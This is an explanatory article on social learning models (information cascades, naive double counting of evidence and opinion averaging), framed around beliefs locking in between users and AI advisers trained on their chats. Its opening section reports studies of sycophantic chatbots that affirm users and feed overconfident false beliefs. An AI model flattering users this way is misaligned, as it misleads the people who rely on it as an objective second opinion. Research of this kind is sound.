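# Mutual Trust Between Humans and AI Advisers: Social Learning Models and the Conditions for Permanent Belief Lock-in

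## What it means to learn from others and to stop learning

Social learning means revising one's beliefs after watching what other people do, seeing how it turns out for them, or talking with them. Economists have modelled it mathematically since the early 1990s, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys this work. The usual question is whether people who each hold a little of the evidence end up believing what all of it together supports. Recent models add an AI system that advises people and also learns from what they say. The people and the AI then trust each other, and a belief can pass from one to the other and back.

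Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a four-day week makes office staff more productive. The developer trains the next version of the model on that conversation, along with many others in which people said much the same. Months later, the user asks the new version whether a four-day week works. It answers yes, and the user becomes surer because this seems to be a second opinion, even though it is partly based on what the user said in the first conversation.

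Companies train AI models on users' conversations. The March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations to improve it unless they opt out, but does not train on data from business products by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, which analyzed the privacy policies of six American developers, found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default.

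People also seem ready to take a chatbot's answer as outside confirmation. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 2,400 people discussed personal conflicts with chatbots, some of which were built to agree with them. Participants rated both kinds of chatbot as objective equally often, but those who talked with the agreeable kind became more convinced that they were in the right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes a sample reflection praising "the more objective standpoint that this AI has". These findings are good evidence of how people interpret a chatbot's answers, but they don't cover the middle of the loop, where a model learns from the same people it later advises.

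### Adding up evidence

In these models, an agent is any human or AI that holds a belief and updates it. A private signal is evidence that only one agent sees. In yes-or-no problems, the signal is correct with some probability q above one half.

Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for revising a belief in the light of a signal. State the belief as odds, then multiply by the likelihood ratio: how probable the signal is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

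log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

Log odds in base 2 are measured in bits. Arbital's online maths guide *Bayes' rule* explains that evidence with a 2:1 likelihood ratio adds one bit, whatever the starting belief. Someone who thinks a claim is one-third likely gives it odds of 1:2, or −1 bit. If they then receive a signal with q = 0.8 that favours the claim, its likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 adds 2 bits. The belief moves to +1 bit, which is odds of 2:1 or a probability of 67%. A second, independent signal of the same kind would raise it to 3 bits, or 89%, while a contrary one would return it to −1 bit.

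This gives a benchmark for successful learning. If the claim is true, a signal with q = 0.8 adds 2 bits to the log-odds four times in five and removes 2 bits one time in five, an average gain of 1.2 bits per signal. As signals accumulate, the log-odds grow without limit. In *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010) set out the general result that people who know how reliable their signals are will almost surely learn the truth from an endless run of them, and will come to agree with one another. They also warn that the result depends heavily on this knowledge. When people are unsure of the reliability, even unlimited evidence can leave them mistaken or divided.

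For quantities such as temperature, the models use averages instead of odds. Each estimate comes with a precision, which is one divided by its variance and reflects how sure its source claims to be. The models combine two independent estimates by averaging them, with each weighted by its precision. The precision of the result is the sum of the two precisions. If a swimmer measures a lake at 20 degrees with precision 4, and a friend independently reports 21.5 degrees with precision 2, the combined estimate is (4 × 20 + 2 × 21.5)/6, or 20.5 degrees, with precision 6.

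That calculation takes the friend's stated confidence at face value. People often don't, so the models include a trust weight, a factor by which an agent scales another's reported belief. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the reported precision. If P is the precision of the listener's own evidence, Q the precision of the speaker's total belief and w the trust weight, the listener ends up with precision P + wQ. For the swimmer, different values of w give the following results.

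| Trust weight w | What the swimmer does with the report | Combined estimate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ignores it | 20.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | treats it as noisier than claimed | 20.3 | 5 |
| 1 | takes it at its stated precision | 20.5 | 6 |
| 2 | treats it as better than claimed | 20.75 | 8 |

In the last row, the swimmer's belief has a precision of 8, although the two measurements have a combined precision of only 6. A weight above 1 makes the swimmer more confident than the measurements justify.

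In other models, "trust" has a more limited meaning. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats each person's trust weights as shares of attention that sum to one, so trusting one source more means trusting another less. Beliefs in that model are single numbers with no precision attached, so there is no stated confidence to inflate. A trust weight of 0.5 therefore means something different there than in the model of Qiu and colleagues.

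### One piece of evidence, counted twice

The discussion so far has assumed that the evidence is independent. When it isn't, even two honest people who do their arithmetic correctly will quickly get the wrong totals.

Ruth wants to know whether a well is contaminated and starts at even odds. A test that is right 80% of the time comes out positive, which puts her at 2 bits, or 80%. She tells Omar, who has no evidence of his own and accepts her view at full weight, so he moves to 2 bits too. The next day Omar mentions that he thinks the well is probably contaminated. Ruth has forgotten, or never knew, where he got the idea, so she adds his 2 bits to the 2 from her test and reaches 4 bits, or 94%. Omar hears this and moves up to match her. She then adds his 4 bits to the 2 from her test and reaches 98.5%. Another round brings her to 99.6%, although the only evidence is still her one test, which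 is wrong 20% of the time.

This is double counting, which means treating a report that already contains one's own or shared evidence as if it were new and independent. Ruth should have added nothing after hearing from Omar.

Suppose Ruth and Omar trust each other less, and each applies a weight of one half to whatever log-odds the other reports. Their confidence now stops climbing. Ruth settles at about 2.7 bits, or 86%, and Omar at 1.3 bits, or 72%. Both should be at 80%. Ruth is too high because she has counted some of her own test twice, and Omar is too low because he has discounted a report that deserved full weight. Discounting keeps their confidence from growing without limit, but it doesn't make either belief correct. Whether their beliefs settle depends on the product of the two weights, which is a quarter here and was one before. The outcome in the human-AI model of Qiu and colleagues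 depends on a product of the same kind.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) works out the general case. It imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and asks how much a follower's agreement should add for an outsider who has already heard the guru. The likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is the guru's own ratio multiplied by a second ratio. This second ratio is the probability that the follower agrees with the guru when the claim is true, divided by the probability that the follower agrees when it is false. A blind follower agrees either way, so the second ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the follower adds nothing, however many followers there are. Someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds nothing if the rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. A follower's agreement supports the claim only if the follower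 has some way of forming the belief that makes agreement more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

*When experts disagree* (2006) replies that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is hard to fault once the second ratio equals 1, so the argument has to be about when that holds for real followers. It might not hold for a follower who picked this guru out of several because the others kept getting things wrong. That follower's agreement gives us new information about the guru, if not about the claim. Omar's agreement gives us none, because he had no evidence and made no such choice.

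*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) summarizes earlier experiments in which people made Ruth's mistake, even in simple set-ups where the sources were mechanically correlated. In an experiment reported in *Social Learning in a Human Society* (2014), pairs of participants exchanged judgments until both stopped changing their minds. In 1,303 of 1,658 trials (79%), the exchange followed a pattern that recycles evidence, which engineers call "data incest". In economics, *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) named the underlying failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias".

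### What "locked in" can mean

Qiu and colleagues informally describe lock-in as a set of ideas, values or beliefs staying dominant while the alternatives dwindle. This description covers moral views as well as factual ones. In the mathematical models, which mostly deal with questions that have a true answer, lock-in means that beliefs no longer respond to evidence that should change them. This can happen in four different ways.

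The public record may stop gaining evidence. In an information cascade, people who act one after another reach a point where each rationally copies the earlier choices, regardless of their own private signal. People still receive private signals, but their choices no longer reveal them, so nobody later can learn from them. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile. People in a cascade are close to indifferent between the options, so a little new public information can end it.

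An estimate may also stop changing while new evidence keeps arriving. In Qiu and colleagues' model, every agent takes a new measurement at every step, but the estimate still converges to a false value if mutual trust is high enough. New measurements add precision at a steady rate, while recycled reports multiply it, so each new measurement contributes a smaller share of the total precision, eventually almost none.

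A consensus can also settle because no more evidence arrives. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, each person gets one signal at the start and none afterwards. People average one another's beliefs and the output of an AI aggregator until everyone agrees. The aggregator is modelled as a weighted average of people's beliefs that is reported back to them. The consensus can be some distance from the plain average of the original signals, which is the best available answer. Because people update by ordinary averaging, a later signal would still shift the consensus. This lock-in is therefore much weaker than the frozen estimate, and using one word for both can cause confusion.

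Finally, a system can settle into a state of false belief that it may never leave. *Learning from Viral Information* (Dasaratha and He, 2022) models readers whose news feed favours popular stories. If the feed favours popularity heavily enough, the system can settle where most circulating stories are wrong. Readers reasonably believe these stories and endorse them, which keeps them popular. Readers still receive new private information, and it determines what some of them endorse, for instance when the stories in their feed are evenly split. Each reader responds rationally to the evidence, but the feed supplies a skewed sample of it. The same system can also settle where most circulating stories are right, and early luck can determine which state it reaches.

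Lock-in is also distinct from error and from overconfidence. If Ruth's one test had been a false positive and she had stopped there, she would have been wrong, but the evidence would still have justified her 80% confidence. In the simulations of Qiu and colleagues, when trust is exactly at the threshold, estimates still move towards the truth, but with more confidence than the evidence warrants. Private signals can be unable to shift a cascade even when everyone in it is barely persuaded, and the cascade may well have settled on the right answer. In the averaging model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a consensus can be wrong without being overconfident, because the model has no measure of confidence.

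*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) counts a simulated conversation as catastrophic if the user at some point reaches 99% confidence in a falsehood. Such a user is wrong and overconfident but has not necessarily stopped learning. Under this definition, the user could still be persuaded out of the belief the next day.

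Much of the difference between the models comes from their starting assumptions. One is about who learns from whom. People may observe those who came before them, learn from their acquaintances, or all consult a single AI that also learns from all of them. Another is about whether new evidence keeps arriving. A population that receives all its signals at the start can do no better than pool them well, so it may end up wrong for lack of evidence. Lack of evidence can't explain the error if the population keeps taking measurements forever.

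The remaining assumption concerns whether agents know where reports come from. To apply Bayes' rule, an agent needs the probability of hearing a given report if the claim is true and if it is false. For a thermometer, these probabilities are fixed properties of the instrument. For a person, as Acemoglu and Ozdaglar point out, they depend on how that person acts, and so on what that person believes and has seen. This was the only step Ruth got wrong. An AI adviser makes the problem harder, because a user would have to know whose opinions went into its training and how many of those people had already consulted it. Knowing the source does not guarantee that agents learn the truth. Dasaratha and He's readers know how the feed selects stories and correct for it, but they can still end up in the false state. In the cascade models of 1992, everyone reasons correctly about where the earlier choices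 came from, but the public record stops improving after a handful of people have acted.

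## Information cascades: when copying others is rational

A choice reveals less than the belief behind it. One buyer may be 51% sure that a car is good and another 99% sure, but a neighbour who sees that both bought the car can't tell which buyer was more confident. In 1992, economists working independently built models in which this loss of detail is enough to stop a group of people who reason perfectly from learning.

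*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. Suppose the growers in a village are deciding whether to switch to a new potato variety, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each grower runs a small private trial, which points to the better variety with probability q = 0.7. They then plant in a fixed order. Each sees what earlier growers planted but not their trial results, and nobody sees a harvest before choosing. Everyone wants only to plant the better variety and knows that the others reason the same way.

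### The first four choosers

Ada chooses first and has only her own trial as evidence. If it favours the new variety, she is 70% sure that variety is better and plants it. Anyone watching can work out what her trial showed.

Ben goes second. If his trial agrees with Ada's, he has two favourable results and is 84% sure. If it disagrees, the two results cancel and leave him at 50%, so the model needs a rule for ties. Suppose an undecided grower follows their own trial result. Ben then plants whatever his trial favoured, and his choice reveals his result just as Ada's did.

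Suppose both have planted the new variety. Cleo knows of two favourable results before she looks at her own. A third would make her 93% sure. An unfavourable one would cancel one of the two and leave her 70% sure. She plants the new variety either way, so an information cascade has begun.

Dev sees three growers with the new variety, but he knows that Cleo would have planted it whatever her trial had shown. He therefore has the same two earlier results that she had, so he copies too, as does everyone after him. Their trials still affect how sure they privately are, but not what they plant, so their choices add no information to the public record.

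If Ada and Ben had chosen differently from each other, their results would have cancelled out. Cleo would then have been in Ada's position and Dev in Ben's, as if no one had chosen before them.

### How often the crowd is wrong

A favourable trial adds log₂(0.7/0.3), or 1.22 bits, to the log-odds that the new variety is better, and an unfavourable one subtracts the same amount. Let d be the number of favourable results revealed by the choices so far, minus the number of unfavourable ones. A grower whose own trial is unfavourable has log-odds of 1.22 × (d − 1) bits. This is a tie when d = 1 but favours the new variety when d = 2, so a cascade starts only when the lead reaches two. The same holds for any q, because each revealed result carries the same weight as the grower's own.

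To find how often the cascade is wrong, take the growers in pairs. Both trials in a pair are right with probability q², which starts a correct cascade. Both are wrong with probability (1 − q)², which starts a wrong one. With probability 2q(1 − q) they split, and the next pair begins afresh. Adding up the chances that the first pair, the second pair or any later one starts a wrong cascade gives

(1 − q)² × [1 + 2q(1 − q) + (2q(1 − q))² + …] = (1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

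With q = 0.7, this is 0.09/0.58, or about 0.155. The first two growers start a cascade 58% of the time, and the chance that no cascade has begun after ten growers is just over 1%.

A grower who ignored the others would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying roughly halves the error. But if the growers had shared their trial results, the majority of 25 trials would have been wrong less than 2% of the time, and more trials would have brought the error closer to zero. In the cascade, the error stays at 15.5% however large the village is.

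Nobody in the cascade is overconfident. Someone who knew only the public record would be 84.5% sure, and cascades are right 84.5% of the time. The growers know that the village may be wrong, but they can't do better by acting differently.

The order in which people choose can matter more than their combined evidence. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, with prior odds of 51 to 49 in favour of A. Ninety-nine of them have a signal for B, but the one with a signal for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal for B cancels the first person's signal for A, so the second person follows the prior odds and also goes to A. Everyone else does the same, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

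### The rule for ties

The 15.5% figure depends on what undecided people do. Banerjee has them follow their own signal, as does the later version of the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues. In the 1992 binary example, they flip a coin. This makes a matching second choice weaker evidence, because Ben might have planted the new variety on a coin flip after an unfavourable trial. His choice then gives Cleo 0.39 bits of evidence instead of 1.22. That is still enough for her to copy, so cascades start sooner and on less evidence. A third convention breaks ties in favour of the public record. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it when extending the model to an AI label that everyone sees. Without a label, Ben would always copy Ada under this rule.

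| What an undecided person does | Chance that a cascade has begun after two people, q = 0.7 | Chance that the cascade is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| follows their own signal | 58% | 15.5% |
| flips a coin | 79% | 24.7% |
| copies the person before | 100% | 30.0% |

Real people rarely face exact ties, but a small difference in the quality of evidence can have the same effect as a tie rule. Suppose Ada's trial is right 71% of the time instead of 70%, and everyone knows it. When Ben's trial disagrees with hers, he no longer faces a tie, so he copies her, and the whole village follows. Making the first chooser slightly better informed has nearly doubled the error rate, to 29%. A public report of the same quality, released before anybody planted, would raise the error rate just as much. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy in their survey. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin,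 the high court of ancient Israel, voted in order from most junior to most senior.

### When some people know nothing

Banerjee's main model has a continuous range of options, and exactly one of them pays off. Each person has a signal with probability α. A signal points to the right option with probability β and otherwise to a random one. People see what others chose but not whether those others had a signal.

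Two people who independently pick the same option out of a continuum must both be right, so a real match would settle the matter. But people without a signal copy someone else, and this can look like a match. Once two people have chosen the same option, the next person follows them unless their own signal coincides with an option that somebody has already chosen. The earlier signal is as good as their own, and the second person's support adds a little to it. A wrong herd therefore forms if the first person with a signal is wrong and someone without a signal comes along before anyone finds the right option. The probability that nobody ever finds it is

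(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

If half the people have signals and a fifth of those signals are right, this comes to two-thirds. If everyone in a large population had chosen without looking at the others, about 10% would have found the right option.

Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices. Anyone without a signal then has to guess at random, so if two early choosers pick the same option, it must be the right one, and everyone later can safely copy them. The early choosers lose the benefit of copying, but in a large population the later ones gain far more.

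### Why rare strong evidence matters

In the potato example, every trial gives 1.22 bits of evidence. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, analyzed other kinds of signal. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how far any single one can move a belief. They are unbounded if there is always some chance of a private signal strong enough to outweigh the public evidence, however strong that evidence is and whichever way it points. With two possible truths, two actions and people who want the same thing, the crowd is certain to end up on the right answer if signals are unbounded, but can settle on the wrong one if they are bounded.

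Suppose each grower's trial produces a score s between 0 and 1. High scores are more common if the new variety is better (density 2s), and low scores are more common if it is worse (density 2 − 2s). A grower who started at even odds and saw a score of 0.05 would put the probability that the new variety is better at 5%. Scores closer to zero are even stronger evidence that it is worse, so these signals are unbounded.

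Now suppose the public record makes the new variety 95% likely to be better. A grower will then plant the old variety only with a score below 0.05. Such a score occurs once in 400 trials if the new variety is better, and almost once in ten if it is not. The first grower to plant the old variety therefore provides evidence of 39 to 1 against the new one, which lowers the public belief from 95% to 33%. One dissenter is enough to overturn the consensus because everyone knows that a grower would dissent only on strong evidence.

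This also shows why the public belief can't get stuck between 0 and 1 in such a population. At any fixed level, growers would dissent more often if the crowd were wrong than if it were right, so an endless run of choices would reveal which was the case. The belief also can't settle at certainty in a falsehood, because the growers apply Bayes' rule correctly. When they are 99% sure, they are wrong only one time in a hundred, and when they approach complete certainty, they are almost never wrong.

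If the densities are instead ½ + s and 3/2 − s, no score can move a grower who starts at even odds above 75% or below 25%. Once the public belief has passed 75%, nobody dissents in either case and the argument fails. Bounded signals that vary continuously can also produce what Smith and Sørensen call a limit cascade, in which the public belief approaches the boundary without reaching it. Dissent is always possible, but from some point on nobody dissents, and the crowd may be wrong.

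The result for unbounded signals offers little practical comfort. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey that no data could distinguish extremely rare strong signals from none at all. Learning can also be so slow that the expected time until the last wrong choice is infinite. And the theorem assumes that people share the same goals. If some growers want high yields and others want the flavour that comes with low ones, the record can settle at a point where the mix of choices would be the same whether the new variety's yield is high or low. Both kinds of grower then continue to choose both varieties, but nobody learns anything from their choices. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning.

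Crowds can also avoid cascades if people choose from a fine enough scale. Suppose people pick a number between 0 and 1, the truth is either 0 or 1, and the penalty is the square of the distance between them. Each person's best choice is then their probability that the truth is 1, so everyone after them can infer their signal. Adding just a few options may not help. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with q = 0.7 and the three options 0, ½ and 1. The first person expects a penalty of 0.30 from following their signal and 0.25 from choosing ½, so they choose ½ whatever the signal. Everyone after them does the same, and the crowd never learns anything. With only 0 and 1 to choose from, the average penalty would eventually have fallen to 0.155.

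Models in which people report numerical beliefs to one another do not have this blockage, so when learning fails in those models, there must be another cause.

### Why cascades break easily

Even after a million growers have planted the new variety, the only public evidence for it is Ada's and Ben's two trials. The growers in this model understand this, though a naive imitator would count a million endorsements. Later adopters therefore don't make the cascade any harder to break, whereas they would if people conformed because they feared punishment or gained from doing what others do.

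Suppose the agricultural college now publishes its own trial, also right 70% of the time, and it favours the old variety. The new variety's public lead falls from two trials to one. The next grower with an unfavourable trial faces a tie and plants the old variety, so choices reveal private evidence again. Under the tie rule used here, the college's trial has to be at least as accurate as one grower's to end the cascade. Under the coin-flip rule, the cascade rests on weaker evidence, and any source that is right more than about 57% of the time could end it. This is why a public signal weaker than a single private one can end a long-lasting cascade, as Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992.

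After a cascade breaks, the village may still go back to the variety it was planting before. If the original cascade was wrong, the growers end up in the right cascade 59% of the time after the college's report. If it was right and the report was misleading, they switch to the wrong one about 5% of the time. Including cases where the report supports what the village is already doing, a single report lowers the overall error rate from 15.5% to about 10%.

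More reports make a correct cascade even more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, with q = 0.75 and the coin-flip rule, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time if there is no public information. An average of one report per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. If reports keep coming indefinitely, the crowd is certain to settle on the right answer.

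As a possible real case, they cite a New Mexico village of 84 growers, where the share planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. The case shows how quickly a popular practice can collapse, but it is weaker evidence for a cascade, because growers who ignored their neighbours might also have tried the corn for its yield and dropped it because of its taste.

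### Cascades in the laboratory

Experimenters can control what each person knows, which is almost impossible in a village. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the best-known test, published in 1997. They used two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held two marked "b" and one marked "a". A die roll decided which urn was in use. Six participants took turns looking privately at one ball, which was then put back, and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Each earned $2 for a correct guess. One ball is a signal with q = 2/3 and provides exactly 1 bit of evidence, so if the first two announcements match, the third person should agree with them even after seeing a ball that favors the other urn.

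In their symmetric design, the earlier announcements gave one urn such a lead in 56 rounds, and cascades formed in 41 of them, or 73%. People do set their own evidence aside in favour of other people's choices. It is harder to tell whether they do so for the right reason, because someone who just went with the majority would behave the same way here.

Researchers also can't tell from announcements whether a person ignored their signal or had one that agreed with the crowd. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) addressed this by eliciting participants' beliefs and giving them signals that varied continuously. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) replicated the original experiment, then changed the incentives and found substantial cascades when participants had a reason to match their reports to other people's. Experience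 doesn't seem to prevent the mistake either. The survey cites an experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

Pooled data suggest that copying too little is the more common error. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker combined 13 experiments on the 1992 model. When participants would have done best to follow others against their own signal, they earned only 53% of the possible payoffs, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random. They gave their own signals much more weight than the evidence justified.

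That stubbornness helps later growers. Suppose each grower counts their own trial as two and a half trials, and the others know this. A lead of two no longer makes growers ignore their own trials, so a cascade starts only at a lead of three. The chance that it is wrong falls from 15.5% to 7.3%. The growers who go against a lead of two do worse themselves, since they plant the better variety only 30% of the time.

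## Naive learning: when people count the same evidence twice

The growers in a cascade know that a whole village may have planted the new potatoes because of just two trials. Suppose instead that they treat every planted field as the result of that grower's own trial. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, call people naive if they understand that choices reveal evidence but don't take into account that earlier choosers were learning from others too.

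In the potato village, naive growers make the same planting choices as rational ones but are far more confident. After ten growers in a row have planted the new variety, a rational newcomer is 84.5% sure that it is better before looking at their own trial. A naive newcomer counts the ten plantings as ten favourable trials, worth 12.2 bits of evidence, and is 99.98% sure, even though the village is still wrong 15.5% of the time.

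Naive growers are also harder to correct. A single contrary report from the agricultural college can break a rational cascade, but after ten plantings the naive village needs nine such reports, plus one more for each additional grower who joins in.

### Certainty from early evidence

A naive crowd can go wrong even if people state exactly how sure they are, although doing so would keep a rational crowd out of cascades. Suppose six appraisers take turns announcing the probability they assign to a painting being genuine. Each has examined it privately and heard all the earlier announcements. The first has 2 bits of evidence that it is genuine, and each of the others has 1 bit of evidence that it is not.

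The right method is to add one's own evidence to the latest announcement, which already contains all the earlier evidence. A naive appraiser adds up all the earlier announcements instead.

| Appraiser | Own evidence (bits) | Correct log-odds | Naive log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | 8 |
| 6 | −1 | −3 | 16 |

By the end, the evidence is 8 to 1 against the painting, but the sixth appraiser puts the odds at more than 65,000 to 1 in its favour. The third appraiser counts the first one's evidence twice, the fourth counts it four times, and the sixth 16 times.

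A strong enough private signal could still overturn this, but the seventh appraiser would need 33 bits of contrary evidence, and the requirement roughly doubles with each person after that. If the evidence is distributed like the growers' scores in the earlier example of unbounded signals, only about one appraiser in four billion would find that much, even when examining a fake. Eyster and Rabin prove that naive crowds can become certain of a falsehood even when signals are unbounded and everyone announces their exact belief. In their simulations with the same distribution of scores, about 11% of naive crowds ended up this way. By the tenth person, 11.2% of the naive crowds gave a true claim a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of the rational ones. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, repaired a gap in their proof that naive beliefs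 always end in certainty, right or wrong, without changing the result.

For rational people, there is a ceiling on confident error. If a claim starts at even odds and is false, the probability that someone who reasons correctly will ever be at least c sure of it at a given point in the sequence is no more than

(1 − c) / c

For 99% confidence, the ceiling is about 1%, whatever people can observe and however many options they have. Rational crowds can be wrong often, as in the potato village, but only if they are fairly unsure.

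Oddly, sustained moderate confidence in a naive crowd is evidence against a claim. If a long run of people all stay above 90% sure but never reach 99%, the claim is probably false. Counting one another's views should have sharply raised their confidence, and only steady contrary private evidence could have held it down.

Naive people who watch others can even do worse than people who know nothing. Suppose again that people pick a number between 0 and 1 and their penalty is the square of its distance from the truth. Always picking ½ gives a penalty of 0.25, while a naive crowd's long-run average is lower, at about 0.11. If the penalty is the fourth power of the distance, always picking ½ gives only about 0.06, but the naive crowd's average is still about 0.11.

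New evidence doesn't necessarily correct naive people's beliefs. Eyster and Rabin also consider three people who take turns forever and get a new private signal each time. Although any of them would learn the truth alone, together they can all become certain of a falsehood, because the weight on each old signal grows every turn by a factor that approaches 1.618. Naive people learn as well as rational people do if each hears only the announcement just before their own, because they then correctly count it once.

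### Misjudging how many people copy

Most people probably know that some others are copying, but misjudge how many. *Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) models this by letting a share p of the population see earlier choices, while everyone else has only a private signal. Those who see the choices believe the share is p̂, which may be too high or too low.

Suppose half the growers copy what they see in their neighbours' fields and have all settled on the worse variety. The other half still follow their own trials, which are right 70% of the time, so the worse variety makes up 65% of new plantings. A grower who knows that half the village copies would expect the popular variety to make up 85% of plantings if it were better and 65% if it were worse, and so eventually discovers the mistake. A grower who thinks that only 10% copy would expect 73% or 37%. The actual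 65% is much closer to 73%, so this grower becomes more and more confident that the worse variety is better.

People can also overestimate how much others copy. When the same growers have settled on the better variety, it makes up 85% of new plantings. Someone who thinks that 90% of the village copies would expect the popular variety's share to be 97% if it were better and 93% if it were worse. Because 85% is closer to 93%, they take it as evidence against the popular variety and abandon a correct consensus, and they will do the same with the next one.

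For this village, Bohren's formulas give cut-offs of about 28% and 69%. If growers believe that fewer than 28% copy, they settle permanently on one variety, which may be the wrong one. If they believe the share is between the two cut-offs, they are certain to end up with the right one. If they believe it is above 69%, they never settle. The true share is 50%, so growers can be far off in either direction and still learn the truth. When the actual share who copy is below 1 − 1/(2q), which is 29% here, even growers who think that nobody copies can't get stuck on the wrong variety, because the independent growers supply too much new evidence.

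These mistakes also affect when public information helps. If people underestimate how much others copy, an early report can stop a false belief from becoming entrenched, while later reports must be stronger or more frequent. If people overestimate copying, a correct consensus lasts only while reports continue. In the rational version, the timing of reports doesn't affect what people eventually believe.

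Eyster and Rabin argue that people can copy too little, as laboratory studies find, and still count the same evidence twice, because a person can read too little into each choice yet treat ten copied choices as ten separate pieces of evidence. In the long run, the weight people give early signals relative to later ones matters more than how much they favour their own. An experiment by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, described by Bohren, gives some direct support for this double counting. Participants with especially accurate signals should have followed them against any cascade, but they broke 65% of cascades after two identical choices and only 15% after five or more. A rational cascade doesn't get stronger as it gets longer, so these participants seem to have treated each copied choice as new evidence.

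### Averaging opinions

Unlike people in a queue, who act once, people in conversation revise their views repeatedly. The usual model of this is a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Everyone starts with an estimate and, in each round, replaces it with a weighted average of the current estimates of the people they listen to, who may include themselves. Each person's trust weights sum to one and never change. If W is the matrix of these weights and p is the list of starting estimates, the estimates after t rounds are Wᵗp. Acemoglu and colleagues start from this rule when they add an AI to the network.

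Golub and Jackson (2010) give a three-person example in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. Suppose Ines, Jonas and Mei want to know how many nests there are in a seabird colony. Ines splits her attention equally between Jonas and Mei, Jonas listens only to Ines, and Mei listens only to Jonas.

| Round | Ines | Jonas | Mei |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 400 |
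| 2 | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 350 | 300 |
| 8 | 350 | 362.5 | 375 |
| eventually | 360 | 360 | 360 |

The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and each person's weight in it is their influence. A person's influence is the total attention they get, with each listener's attention weighted by that listener's own influence. Jonas gives Ines all his attention, so her influence equals his. Mei gets half of Ines's attention and nothing else, so her influence is half of Ines's. The three influences must sum to one, so they are 2/5 for Ines, 2/5 for Jonas and 1/5 for Mei. The consensus is (2 × 200 + 2 × 400 + 600)/5 = 360.

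This calculation doesn't depend on who knows most. Suppose Mei counted through a telescope, and her estimate has eight times the precision of each of the others. The best combined estimate would be (200 + 400 + 8 × 600)/10 = 540, but the group still ends at 360. Over many such cases, the consensus would have 2.6 times the variance of Mei's own count, so she would do better not to talk to her friends.

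The weights might have been reasonable at first. DeMarzo and colleagues point out that people should weight each estimate by its precision in the first round, when the estimates are still independent. People go wrong by keeping the same weights in later rounds, when the reports already include information from one another. This error, called persuasion bias, makes well-connected people influential whether or not they are accurate.

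Everyone else in a large village talks to Hana, the shopkeeper, and to nobody else. They are all estimating the same quantity and start with equally reliable guesses, so in each round everyone takes a simple average of their own guess and those they hear. Hana's first guess is 30 too high, while the other villagers' errors average out to zero. After one round, Hana has averaged the whole village's guesses and is almost exactly right. But the others have each moved halfway towards her first guess, so they are now 15 too high on average. When Hana averages again, she counts her own first guess a second time, because it is now part of theirs, and she ends up about 15 too high as well. Her error then falls to 7.5, rises to 11.25 and eventually settles at about 10.

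DeMarzo and colleagues also use persuasion bias to explain why people's views on unrelated issues often line up on a single left-right scale. Repeated averaging shrinks some disagreements faster than others. In a population of two close-knit groups with few contacts between them, differences within each group soon disappear, but the difference between the groups lasts much longer. For a while, knowing which group someone belongs to is enough to predict their position on every issue.

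### When large groups learn the truth

Hana's influence is one-third and stays close to that however large the village grows, so her errors can keep even a very large village from the truth. Golub and Jackson show that when starting estimates are independent and right on average, everyone's opinion converges on the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence shrinks towards zero.

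The error in the consensus is the sum of everyone's starting errors, each multiplied by that person's influence. If the starting errors all have variance σ², the variance of the consensus is σ² times the sum of the squared influences. Since the influences sum to one, the sum of their squares is between m² and m, where m is the largest influence. The variance of the consensus therefore approaches zero exactly when m does.

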